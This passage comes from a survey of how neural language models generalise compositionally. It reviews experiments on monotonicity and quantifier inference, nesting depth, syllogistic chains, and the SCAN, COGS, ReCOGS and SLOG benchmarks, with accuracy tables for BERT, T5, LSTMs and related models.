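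Khandelwal and Pavlick also swapped vectors between runs, as Geiger and colleagues had done. They took a vector from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of one word into German, and inserted it into a run in which it was translating the opposite of another word into Spanish. The second run's original answer became much less likely. The Spanish translation of the first word's opposite became more likely, as expected if the vector carried that opposite and the model used it. But the first run's German answer gained about as much, so the vector also carried information about the German task or its answer.

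They expected the compositional route to generalise better to new combinations, but didn't test this. The logit lens detects an intermediate answer only if the model stores it in a form close to the vector for a word. Chang and colleagues found that small models may store such results in other forms, so some of the cases that look direct may involve an intermediate step that the logit lens missed.

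### Can matching produce an intermediate answer?

Experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that finding an intermediate answer in a model is not enough to show that it combines two learned inferences. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on two-step functions with randomly chosen outputs, so the models had little to learn from except which parts of the input were interchangeable. When two inputs led to the same intermediate result, the models learned to represent them with similar vectors, and causal tests showed that the answers depended on these vectors. When training showed two inputs to be equivalent in more contexts, their vectors became more similar and the models were more accurate on new combinations.

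Learning by matching can thus create an internal state that works like the result of a first step, but it needs a lot of data. In the two-step task, the number of training examples required for near-perfect accuracy grew with the number of symbols raised to the power 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required nearly five times as many examples. This growth rate stayed the same when Chang and colleagues increased the models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that a high score on unseen combinations may also reflect matching when a new combination computes the same thing as an old one.

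An intermediate answer is also of little use if the model can't use it for the second step. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. It learned every fact separately, but only some also appeared in two-hop chains. The model eventually handled new chains if their second fact had appeared in other chains. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long the training lasted.

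To find out why the model failed on some two-hop chains, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector for the entity linking the two facts with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. Later in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, so it had learned a consistent representation of the result of the first hop. The problem was in the upper layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only need to pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to apply that fact to an entity from the first hop. Training the upper layers further on single facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words, greatly improved performance on the failing chains, although this training included no two-hop examples.

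BERT may have had a similar problem in Yanaka and colleagues' test. It was trained on the SICK step only as a separate pair of sentences, never after a verb, so it could have learned the step in a form it couldn't use within a longer inference. This is only an analogy, since pretraining couldn't help Zhang and colleagues' model with invented facts, while BERT had been pretrained on a great deal of English. But it shows how a network can have learned both steps, represent the result of the first and still fail to combine them.

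Experimenters can sometimes change a pretrained model's final answer by changing an intermediate one. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), they gave a model that handles both images and text a picture of the Canadian flag and asked it to name the administrative division containing that country's capital. When they altered only the internal components related to the country, the answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Also altering the components related to the capital gave them better control over the answer. The model was evidently using the country to reach the answer, which a fixed association between the flag and Ontario wouldn't explain. But these facts are well known and may have occurred together in pretraining, so the example is evidence about how the model combines familiar facts and doesn't show whether it can combine them in new ways.

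## Does the ability survive a change in sentence structure, depth or length?

SETI's composites pair familiar verbs and clauses in new ways, but they all keep the same sentence structure. People can also draw a familiar inference from a sentence whose structure is unfamiliar, such as one with an extra phrase at the front or one clause inside another. Quantifiers such as "some" and "no" are useful for testing whether models can do this, because their inferences follow simple rules and speakers can nest them to any depth.

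### Monotonicity inference

If some puppies ran, then some dogs ran, because all puppies are dogs. Linguists call "some" upward monotone because the sentence stays true when a more general term replaces "puppies". "No" is downward monotone because it allows replacement with a more specific term, so "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran" but not "No animals ran". A quantifier such as "at least six or at most two" is neither. According to *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), neural networks learn more monotone quantifiers more easily, so "some" and "no" should cause little difficulty by themselves.

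Nesting can reverse whether a more general or a more specific word can replace a noun. In "Some puppies which chased no cats ran", "puppies" can become the more general "dogs", but "cats" can only become something more specific, such as "small cats". Two downward quantifiers cancel out, so "No lions that chased no dogs ran" entails "No lions that chased no animals ran", since any lion that chased no animals also chased no dogs. The direction for a noun is the product of +1 for each upward quantifier it falls under and −1 for each downward one. In the lion sentence, "dogs" falls under two downward quantifiers, which gives −1 × −1 = +1, so a more general word can replace it.

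The label depends on whether the replacement goes in the permitted direction. After "no", a more specific word gives an entailment and a more general one doesn't, so a model can't infer the label from the quantifier alone, whereas in SETI it can often infer the label from the verb.

### Unseen pairs of quantifier and replacement

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, generated their own training data because ordinary NLI datasets contain few monotonicity inferences. BERT-base fine-tuned on MultiNLI alone scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 46.9% on simple monotonicity inferences, where chance is 50%. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) reports similar scores of 45% to 58% on three other monotonicity tests for BERT-base and GPT-2 trained on SNLI.

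The generated sentences use four upward quantifiers ("some", "a few", "at least three" and "more than three") and four downward ones ("no", "few", "at most three" and "less than three"). The seven kinds of replacement include swapping "dogs" for "animals" and adding an adjective, an adverb or a relative clause. Half of the pairs are entailments, and a theorem prover confirmed the labels.

Eight quantifiers and seven kinds of replacement make 56 combinations. The smallest training set covers 14 of them by pairing one quantifier with every kind of replacement, and one kind of replacement with every quantifier. The test uses the other 42. For example, a model might learn that "Some small dogs ran" entails "Some dogs ran" and that "No animals ran" entails "No dogs ran". It then has to judge whether "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran".

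Yanaka and colleagues compared BERT with an LSTM and a TreeLSTM, a variant that also receives each sentence's grammatical structure. With the smallest training set, BERT scored about 75% and the other two were close to chance. After the team added one upward and one downward quantifier with every kind of replacement to the training set, BERT scored 100% on the remaining quantifiers. The LSTM and TreeLSTM improved as the training set grew but never reached 100%.

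BERT could have reached both scores by learning which quantifiers are interchangeable. Suppose "some" appears in the training data with every replacement, and "a few" shares only one of them. BERT could learn that the two behave alike on that replacement, treat them alike on the rest, and get all the upward cases right. It would have no similar quantifier to copy for "no". If it guessed on the downward cases, and these made up half the test, it would score 75%. Adding one downward quantifier with every replacement would give it one to copy, and the score would rise to 100%. Separate scores for upward and downward quantifiers would test this explanation. To do well from the smallest training set, a model must work out that "no" reverses the inferences "some" permits, and BERT may not have done so.

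### An extra phrase at the front

The team also tested the models on sentences with an adverb or a short phrase at the front, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran" and "Near the shore, several small dogs ran". The same words open both the premise and the hypothesis, so they don't affect the inference. Yet all three models became significantly less accurate, and their accuracy fell further as the sentences became less like those in training. Yanaka and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the beginning of each sentence, where the quantifier had always appeared during training.

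The test moves words familiar from fine-tuning, such as "slowly", from after the verb to the start of the sentence, so it tests what Hadley calls strong systematicity. One could call it unfair because the fine-tuning data never showed that an opening phrase makes no difference, but BERT's pretraining data must have included many sentences with opening phrases.

Some more recent models are also sensitive to changes that don't affect the logic. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested how models reason from sets of rules with negation. All the open models they tested were sensitive to rule order in more than half of the cases where reordering made no logical difference. However, two frontier models scored 100% on the main test set.

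### New words in a familiar frame

Another kind of test keeps the sentence pattern and changes the words. "All Jabberwocks flug" contradicts "Some Jabberwocks don't flug", whatever "Jabberwocks" and "flug" mean. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) uses sentences like these to test whether "all", "some" and "not" keep their meanings next to unfamiliar nouns and verbs. It defines systematicity as words making the same contribution to meaning in every context.

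They trained four sentence encoders on an artificial language with ordinary quantifiers and negation. On new sentences made from known words, the encoders scored between 93% and 96%. Goodwin and colleagues then introduced 20 sets of new nouns and verbs and ran three tests:

- They changed a known word in a pair that the encoder had labelled correctly, for example "all" to "some", and checked whether it also got the new pair right.
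- They used the same noun and verb in both sentences, so that the answer depended only on the known words.
- They reversed the order of two sentences that the encoder had labelled correctly. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first.

They measured accuracy and how much it varied between the sets of new words. Every set provides the same information, so a systematic model should do equally well on all of them.

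The encoders did worst on pairs in which exactly one sentence must be true, like the two about Jabberwocks. When both sentences used the same noun and verb, accuracy on these pairs ranged from 24% to 91%, depending on the encoder. With about nine times as much training data, it ranged from 74% to 86%. When encoders trained on the smaller set labelled a pair of this kind correctly, they also labelled the reversed pair correctly only 57% to 67% of the time, and this rate varied widely between sets of words. For every other logical relation, the rate was at least 87%.

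These results show that a model can score about 95% on new sentences and still treat "not" inconsistently. They are weak evidence about BERT or T5, because none of the encoders was a pretrained transformer and the new words had random vectors that training never adjusted.

### Deeper and shallower nesting

In one of two experiments on nesting, Yanaka and colleagues trained models on all eight quantifiers in simple sentences, but on only some of them in sentences with a nested clause. They then tested the models on the remaining quantifiers in nested sentences, such as "Several animals that chased several dogs ran". BERT scored slightly above chance, and the other models scored at or below it. Adding more quantifiers to the nested training sentences didn't help.

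This failure is more informative than the one with opening phrases because a model could have found the answers by substituting one quantifier for another, as it could in the first experiment. In simple sentences, "few" and "no" support the same inferences, and the nested training data showed how some quantifiers of each direction behave. BERT managed this substitution in simple sentences but barely at all in nested ones.

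In the other experiment, the quantifiers were all familiar but the depth was new. A sentence of depth 1 has no nested clause, and each further level adds one. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over five runs.

| Depths in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 44.1% | 47.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 75.2% | 55.0% | 49.9% |
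| 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.9% | 53.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.1% |
| 1 to 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 only | 36.4% | 100% | 47.6% | 61.7% | 42.6% |
| 3 only | 49.6% | 49.8% | 100% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 only | 50.3% | 49.6% | 50.2% | 100% | 49.7% |
| 5 only | 49.9% | 49.1% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 100% |

BERT had to be trained on some nesting before it could handle deeper nesting. It then partly succeeded with one extra level, and did better the more levels it had trained on, but its scores fell close to chance with two extra levels. Its scores also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points at depth 3 after training on depths 1 and 2. The TreeLSTM scored 86.4% in the same test and was more consistent, so information about grammatical structure seems to have helped. However, its score also dropped at depth 4, to 58.6%.

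Mixing MultiNLI into the training data lowered BERT's score at depth 3 from 75.2% to 67.8%. The models became more likely to reject an entailment when the hypothesis contained a phrase missing from the premise. That cue often works in MultiNLI, but it leads to the wrong answer when "no dogs" in the premise becomes "no small dogs" in the hypothesis.

#### Is depth the problem, or length?

In this dataset, deeper sentences are also longer, averaging 4.6 words at depth 1 and 16.6 at depth 4. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) separates depth from length using logical formulas made of "and", "or" and "not", which can have more operators without more levels of nesting. The paper trains a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on formulas with up to five operators, then varies depth and length independently. With length held constant,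 the average correlation between depth and accuracy was −0.92. With depth held constant, the correlation between length and accuracy was only −0.21.

Length still affected accuracy just beyond the training range. At depth 4, accuracy fell from 100% with five operators to 70% with seven, then stayed between 66% and 80%. At depth 7, it was close to chance at every length.

He attributes the effect of depth to the transformer's fixed number of layers, arguing that each layer can resolve only one level. Two results count against this explanation. First, models with four and eight layers differed by no more than one percentage point at any depth up to 10, although eight layers should have been enough for depths 6 to 8. Second, BERT-base has 12 layers and scored 100% on sentences of depth 5 when its training included them. A shortage of layers can't explain either failure, so the models must have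 learned a procedure that worked only for the depths they had seen.

Models that can write out intermediate steps can solve deeper proofs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on logic puzzles that require long proofs. Training on deeper proofs consistently extended the range of depths it could solve. The models trained to depths of 12 and 14 fell to chance only at about three times those depths. BERT was already near chance at twice its training depth, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

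#### Failing on the simpler sentence

The lower half of the table shows a stranger result, in which BERT, after training only on depth-3 sentences, labelled new ones perfectly but was at chance on sentences like "Some dogs ran". The depth-3 sentences include "Some elephant no rabbit which touched a few dogs hit rushed", which many English speakers would need to read several times.

Some of these failures are more informative than others. A model trained only on depth 2 could have every direction backwards, with "some" downward and "no" upward, and still label every depth-2 sentence correctly, because two reversed directions combine to give the same result as two correct ones. It would label every simple sentence wrongly. (This assumes that the replacement always affects the innermost noun, as it does in the published examples.) The 36.4% at depth 1 may therefore partly reflect an ambiguity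 in the data, and training only on depth 4 leaves the same ambiguity. Training on depth 3 does settle the directions, because three reversed directions give the wrong answer. BERT's 49.6% on simple sentences after that training is better evidence that it hadn't learned how each quantifier works.

### Shorter and longer chains

A chain such as "All a are b, all b are c, all c are d" can grow without nesting, because each link repeats the same step. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) used such chains in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* to test unseen shorter and unseen longer inferences separately. They worked with syllogistic logic, in which a statement about two groups can take four forms: all members of the first belong to the second, none do, some do, or some don't. Seven types of inference combine these statements, and most contain more than one chain.

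They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base (a compact version of T5) and OpenAI's larger GPT-4o-mini on two tasks. In premise selection, the model receives about 40 statements made from nonsense words and a conclusion that follows from them. It must pick out exactly the statements needed to prove it. In proof by contradiction, the model must find a statement that the original set proves false but that would follow if the conclusion were false.

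For each type of inference, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues removed either the five shortest or the five longest chain lengths from training and tested the models on the removed lengths. The control models trained on every length.

| Task and model | Short chains, seen in training | Short chains, unseen | Long chains, seen in training | Long chains, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise selection, T5 | 99% | 84% | 79% | 80% |
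| Premise selection, GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 76% | 83% | 82% |
| Proof by contradiction, T5 | 99% | 67% | 76% | 71% |
| Proof by contradiction, GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 85% | 88% | 86% |

Removing short chains from training lowered scores on them by 13 to 32 percentage points, while removing long chains lowered scores on those by at most 5. The scores on unseen lengths alone don't show this difference. In premise selection, T5 scored 84% on unseen short chains and 80% on unseen long ones, but long chains were hard even for models that had trained on them. The team describes the drop on short chains as a failure of compositionality, which they define as the ability to recover a simple inference from complex ones.

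The loss also depended on the type of inference. In premise selection, both models did fairly well on a single unseen short chain, with T5 scoring 99% and GPT-4o-mini 89%. They did worst on a type that combines two chains with a "some ... are not" statement. For example, if all penguins are birds, all eagles are flying animals, and some penguins are not flying animals, then some birds are not eagles. When short inferences of this type were missing from training, T5's score on them fell from 96% to 35%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 91% to 20%.

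Part of the loss comes from strict marking. GPT-4o-mini sometimes selected all the necessary statements plus some unneeded ones, which still allows a valid proof. Counting those answers as correct would raise its score on unseen short chains from 76% to about 85%, and by 26 percentage points at the shortest length. The model had trained only on long chains and seems to have kept producing long answers. T5 would gain only 2 points overall, so most of its errors were more serious. Both models also invented premises that weren't in the original set.

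A second study confirms the asymmetry but finds that accuracy also falls on unseen long chains. Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, gave a similar premise-selection task to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model scored 80.8% on unseen long chains and 71.1% on unseen short ones. When its training had included every length, it scored 94.1% on the long chains and 97.3% on the short ones. Leaving out long chains therefore lowered accuracy on them by about 13 points, and leaving out short ones lowered it by about 26.

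The errors again reflected the chain lengths seen in training. On unseen long chains, about 90% of the wrong answers left out part of a chain. On unseen short chains, a substantial share included unnecessary premises. Bertolazzi and colleagues got better results with a form of meta-learning, placing three solved examples of the same type of inference before each training question. This raised the largest model's scores to 90.0% on long chains and 76.2% on short ones, even though the examples came from the lengths seen in training.

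Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 88% on both short and long chains when given three examples. Fine-tuning on a restricted range of lengths may therefore create much of the asymmetry. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models and found that some judged the logic of syllogisms perfectly.

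### Leaving the combining to a prover

Vargas Guzmán and colleagues also connected their fine-tuned models to a symbolic prover, a program that builds proofs by applying fixed rules. The prover alone can find a proof of any conclusion that follows, but it may try an enormous number of combinations first. In the hybrid system, one language model suggests which premises to use and the other suggests promising contradictions. The prover searches the suggested premises first and, if that fails, starts again with the full set.

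A bad suggestion can waste time but can't produce a false proof or prevent the prover from finding a valid one. The prover alone needed about 500,000 steps for a typical proof, and the hybrid needed about 250. When the models had never trained on short chains, their weakness on those chains slowed the hybrid to about 500 steps with GPT-4o-mini and 1,300 with T5, but its answers were still correct.

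The saving is as large as it is partly because the baseline prover searches blindly. Finding a chain of "all" statements amounts to finding a path through a network, which standard algorithms do quickly. The step counts also leave out the language models' computation and cover only conclusions that follow from the premises. When a conclusion doesn't follow, the hybrid still has to search the full set of premises. The system shows that an unreliable model can be useful in reasoning, but the inferences are combined by a program that already has the rules.

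### Which changes do models tolerate?

Fine-tuned models do best when they can apply a procedure learned in training to new material. BERT could apply a familiar replacement after a different quantifier, and T5 and GPT-4o-mini could select premises from unfamiliar sets of statements full of nonsense words. Models can often handle longer chains too, since each added link requires the same step. The encoders' trouble with negation shows that models can fail even when a familiar frame contains new words. Models have much more difficulty when a familiar word moves to a new position, when one quantifier changes the effect of another at a new depth, or when they have to make a simple inference after training only on complex ones.

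Some newer models can combine two reversals without fine-tuning. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim was true, false or undetermined. If both sentences describe the same event, the claim is true when both or neither contain "not", and false when only one does. The signs multiply as they do in monotonicity. Qwen3-8B was almost perfect on all four combinations, and it scored 98.9% with two irrelevant assumptions added.

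Doan and colleagues then swapped parts of the model's internal vectors between examples. When they transferred the part associated with negation in the claim, the answer changed as predicted at least 88% of the time in every control test. The corresponding figure for negation in the assumption was 70%. The representations also carried over to other ways of expressing negation. Four of the seven models they tried scored below 60% when the assumption and the claim described different events, so not all models of this size had the ability. The two negations were in separate sentences, so these results don't show whether Qwen3-8B could handle the nested quantifiers that BERT failed on.

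## How do the results compare with those on SCAN and COGS?

The best-known tests of compositional generalisation, SCAN and COGS, use translation instead of inference. A model converts an English command or sentence into a formal sequence, which is usually marked correct only if every symbol is right. The original experiments trained small networks from scratch, so their results show what a network can learn from the examples alone, without the knowledge of English that BERT and T5 gained in pretraining.

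### SCAN: from commands to actions

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. The dataset contains 20,910 simple commands, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. The commands are built from 13 words, and the sequences from 6 actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" means repeating an action three times, and "and" means doing the first part before the second.

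Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then output the actions one by one. They split the commands into training and test sets in four ways.

| What the training data left out | Best accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
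| "Jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the network trains on one short command, "jump" or "turn left", only on its own, and on every other verb in all its combinations. It then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice", having learned both "jump" and "run twice". The training data gives more help with "turn left", because the answer to "walk left" also includes the action LTURN and so shows how that action fits into longer sequences, while JUMP appears only as the answer to "jump".

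The network's internal vectors reflect this difference. The vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 (identical directions would give 1). The command closest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network hadn't learned to treat "jump" as the same kind of verb, so what it had learned about "run twice" didn't transfer to "jump twice".

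The network scored well on "turn left", but its abilities still had gaps like those in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book. In one typical run, all 45 errors were on commands that combined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" with another instruction. For example, the network failed on "jump right and turn left" even though it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice".

Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in a small English-to-French translation experiment. After training on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its translation, the network correctly translated only one of eight sentences such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

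### COGS: from sentences to logical forms

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used sentence types that make up 70% to 80% of English sentences in five collections of text. The model translates each sentence into a logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. For "A dog found the ball", the answer is:

`*ball(x_4) ; dog(x_1) AND find.agent(x_2, x_1) AND find.theme(x_2, x_4)`

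The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, so x_1 is a dog, x_2 is an event of finding and x_4 is the ball. The asterisk stands for "the". The dog is the agent, which does the finding, and the ball is the theme, which is found.

The COGS training set has 24,155 examples, and the out-of-distribution test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of novelty. Eighteen kinds are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a structure seen in training only with other words. The other three are structural, meaning that the sentence combines familiar structures into a new one, regardless of the words used. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates.

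For many lexical cases, the training data has only one example of the word in question. Kim and Linzen also tried 100 examples. The table shows some of the results for their transformer.

| Kind | In training | In the test | Accuracy, 1 example | Accuracy, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | 99% | 99% |
| Lexical | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. | 31% | 86% |
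| Lexical | shark (alone) | A shark examined the child. | 17% | 83% |
| Structural | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | 0% | 0% |
| Structural | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. | 0% | 0% |

The extra examples concern single words, so they couldn't directly help with the structural cases. Across all 21 kinds, the transformer scored 35% with one example and 63% with 100, while two LSTMs scored 16% and 32% with one example. All three networks scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences of the kinds seen in training.

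### How much did better training help?

Some of the poor results came from the way researchers had trained the networks. Kim and Linzen used early stopping, which ends training once the error on a validation set stops falling. Their validation sentences came from the same distribution as the training data, and networks soon labelled nearly all of them correctly. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) continued training past that point, and the transformer's accuracy on the new combinations rose from 35% to 65%. After a few more changes, including to how the network scales its input vectors, accuracy reached 81%. The transformer's in-distribution score barely changed, so researchers could not have told from that score that training had ended too soon.

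Eighteen of the 21 kinds of generalisation in COGS are lexical, so a model that solved only those would score 86%. The transformer's 81% therefore doesn't mean that it had learned most of what COGS tests. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) collects separate lexical and structural scores, including those for BART and T5 from *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*.

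| Model | Pretrained? | Lexical cases | Phrase on the subject | Deeper clauses | Deeper phrases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues' transformer | No | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| BART | Yes | 91% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 79% |
| T5 | Yes | 97% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 83% |

All three models nearly solved the lexical cases but made almost no progress on the structural ones. Pretraining on English text made little difference on either kind of case once the network without pretraining had better settings.

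Csordás and colleagues also returned to SCAN's test of longer action sequences. Many transformers represent the order of their input and output by giving each position its own vector, so a network trained on answers of up to 22 actions has not been trained to use the vector for position 23. Relative position vectors instead encode how far apart two items are. Using them raised the accuracy of one version of the transformer from 21% to 100% when training included answers of up to 26 actions. With the original limit of 22, its accuracy was only 20%.

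The remaining failure wasn't about length alone, because the original length test also withholds some combinations from training. Training examples are limited to 22 actions, which excludes "jump around left thrice" because it takes 24. Combinations missing for this reason make up about 80% of the test. The transformer's 20% is what a model would score if it could extend familiar combinations to any length but couldn't produce the missing ones, although Csordás and colleagues don't give the separate scores that would confirm this.

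### Did pretraining help?

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, compared T5 with and without its pretrained weights on SCAN and CFQ. CFQ is the larger of the two datasets that Keysers and colleagues used for their graded measure of novelty. In CFQ, the model translates a question about films into a database query, with placeholders standing for names. For example, "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" requires four clauses: M0 directed M2, M1 directed M2, M0 directed M3 and M1 directed M3. The hardest test sets are those whose combinations differ most from the training set's by Keysers and colleagues' measure.

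| Test | T5-small, not pretrained | T5-small | T5-base | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" in longer commands | 1.4% | 84.1% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 5.3% | 31.8% | 33.2% | 49.2% |
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 19.4% | 10.9% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| SCAN, most different combinations | 0.9% | 6.9% | 15.4% | 9.1% |
| CFQ, most different combinations | 21.4% | 28.0% | 31.2% | 40.9% |

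Pretraining had its largest effect on "jump", where Lake and Baroni's networks had failed. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives similar words similar vectors, which would let the model substitute "jump" for "run". Swapping words is less useful when the new part is a phrase such as "around right", and it doesn't help a model write longer answers. The largest model did worse than all the smaller ones on the length test.

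Furrer and colleagues also rewrote the CFQ queries to combine the four clauses above into one that is closer to the wording of the question. They report a new best score of 42.1% for the 11-billion-parameter model, but with an uncertainty of about ±9 percentage points, this is no real evidence of an improvement on 40.9%.

Accuracy on CFQ depends heavily on how much the test combinations differ from those in training. Keysers and colleagues found that their measure of this difference explained 81% to 88% of the variation in the scores of three networks, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%. However, Moisio and colleagues think their results with more varied training data conflict with this account.

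### How much of the difficulty came from the notation?

Wu and colleagues showed that many errors on COGS came from its notation for logical forms, which is only one way to write down a meaning. In the training answers, the symbol "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, does so 4,279 times. A network that has learned this pattern tends to write "x" where a name belongs. Wu and colleagues deleted the "x" and the underscore from every variable, leaving just the number. This raised the transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on sentences like "James rolled Paula", where "Paula" had appeared in training only in isolation.

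More deeply nested sentences posed another problem because they need longer answers and higher position numbers than any in training, so a network may never have been trained to produce some of those numbers. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the positions, which produced longer answers without deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these examples added to the training data, both a transformer and an LSTM far surpassed the best published scores on deeper sentences.

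Much of the difficulty in COGS comes from having to write an unusually long answer. Output length can't explain BERT's trouble with nested quantifiers in Yanaka and colleagues' experiment, because BERT always answered with a single label. BERT had to work out how one quantifier affects another, so the two failures seem to have different causes even though they look similar.

Errors on phrases attached to the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned", were harder to fix. In training, such phrases occur only with objects, which come late in the sentence and so have high position numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some of these objects to the front and scattered "um" through the sentences to vary the numbers, which raised the transformer's score from 0% to about 20%. They then added sentences with a different kind of phrase on the subject, such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". The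 transformer scored 25% when the notation marked the new phrases differently from phrases like "on the table", and 83% when it marked both in the same way.

Wu and colleagues attribute the original failure mostly to the numbering. The last result suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because the added sentences not only vary the numbers but also give the network examples of subjects with a phrase attached, using a shared notation that marks the two kinds of phrase as belonging together. The examples with "beside" provided similar evidence in Jabbar and colleagues' experiment.

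### ReCOGS and SLOG

Wu and colleagues used these findings to build ReCOGS. For "A dog found the ball", one possible answer in ReCOGS is `*ball(40) ; dog(12) ; find(7) AND agent(7, 12) AND theme(7, 40)`. The numbers are now arbitrary, and an answer still counts as correct if its numbers are changed consistently or its clauses are reordered. The training data also includes longer examples and sentences with the object moved to the front.

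ReCOGS is harder than COGS overall, partly because a network can no longer copy the variable numbers in its output from the word positions. But the networks get at least some sentences of every kind right. On sentences with a phrase attached to the subject, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%, while both scored zero on COGS.

An earlier revision removed the variables, and models did much better on it. Wu and colleagues object that this loses part of the meaning. The revision's representation of "A zebra needs to walk" mentions a zebra twice without recording that both mentions refer to the same zebra. Keeping track of such links is one of the hard parts of interpreting a sentence, so the higher scores come partly from an easier task.

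*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) addressed a different weakness of COGS, which is that only a small share of its cases are structural. It keeps the three structural cases from COGS and adds 14. Several involve a gap, a place where a phrase would stand in an ordinary statement. For example, a model might train on "Who saw the cat?" and "What did Emma see?", then translate "Who did Noah give the cake to?", where the gap comes after "to".

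SLOG also separates depth from length better than COGS does. Its training sentences have up to two levels of nesting or exactly four, and its test includes sentences with three levels and with five to twelve. If a model fails at three levels, the cause can't be that the sentences are longer than any in training. Li and colleagues also added standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training data, so that these phrases no longer appear only as objects.

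None of the transformers that Li and colleagues tested, including pretrained T5 and LLaMA models, scored above 40.6% on SLOG. A parser with built-in representations of sentence structure reached 70.8% but had trouble with the new gaps. The transformers often repeated sequences that had been common in training and struggled when a word depended on a distant one.

The 40.6% on SLOG is higher than the near-zero scores on COGS's structural cases, but it isn't evidence of progress on those cases, because SLOG's training data is more helpful and some of its new questions, such as "Who wanted to sleep?", keep the word order of a statement.

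### The two lines of work side by side

The table compares SETI with the original experiments on SCAN and COGS.

| | SETI | SCAN | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One of two labels | An exact sequence of up to 48 actions | An exact logical form of up to 480 symbols |
| Score from guessing | About 50% | Near zero | Near zero |
| What training withholds | Pairings of verbs and sentence pairs, or a composition rule | A word's use in longer commands, or longer answers | A word's use in a structure, a phrase's position, or deeper nesting |
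| Models | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch |
| In-distribution accuracy | 80% to nearly 100% | Up to 99.8% | 96% to 99% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | Close to the in-distribution score in some settings, 50% or lower in others | 1.2% to 90.3%, depending on the test | 16% to 35% overall |

#### Where the results agree

On the inference tests, as on SCAN and COGS, a high in-distribution score is a very poor predictor of performance on new combinations. In Csordás and colleagues' experiments, two versions of the same network could score equally well on familiar kinds of sentence but differ by more than 40 percentage points on new ones.

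Tests that look equally hard can also give very different results. The network was trained on the short commands "turn left" and "jump" only in isolation, but its best scores were 90% for "turn left" and 1% for "jump". The two variants of SETI's harder Task 3 showed the same contrast. In both cases, the results differed because clues elsewhere in the training data made the right answer easy to find in one test but not in the other.

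Models usually handle new words in familiar structures more easily than new structures. The nearest parallel in inference is that BERT succeeds with new quantifiers in simple sentences but not in nested ones.

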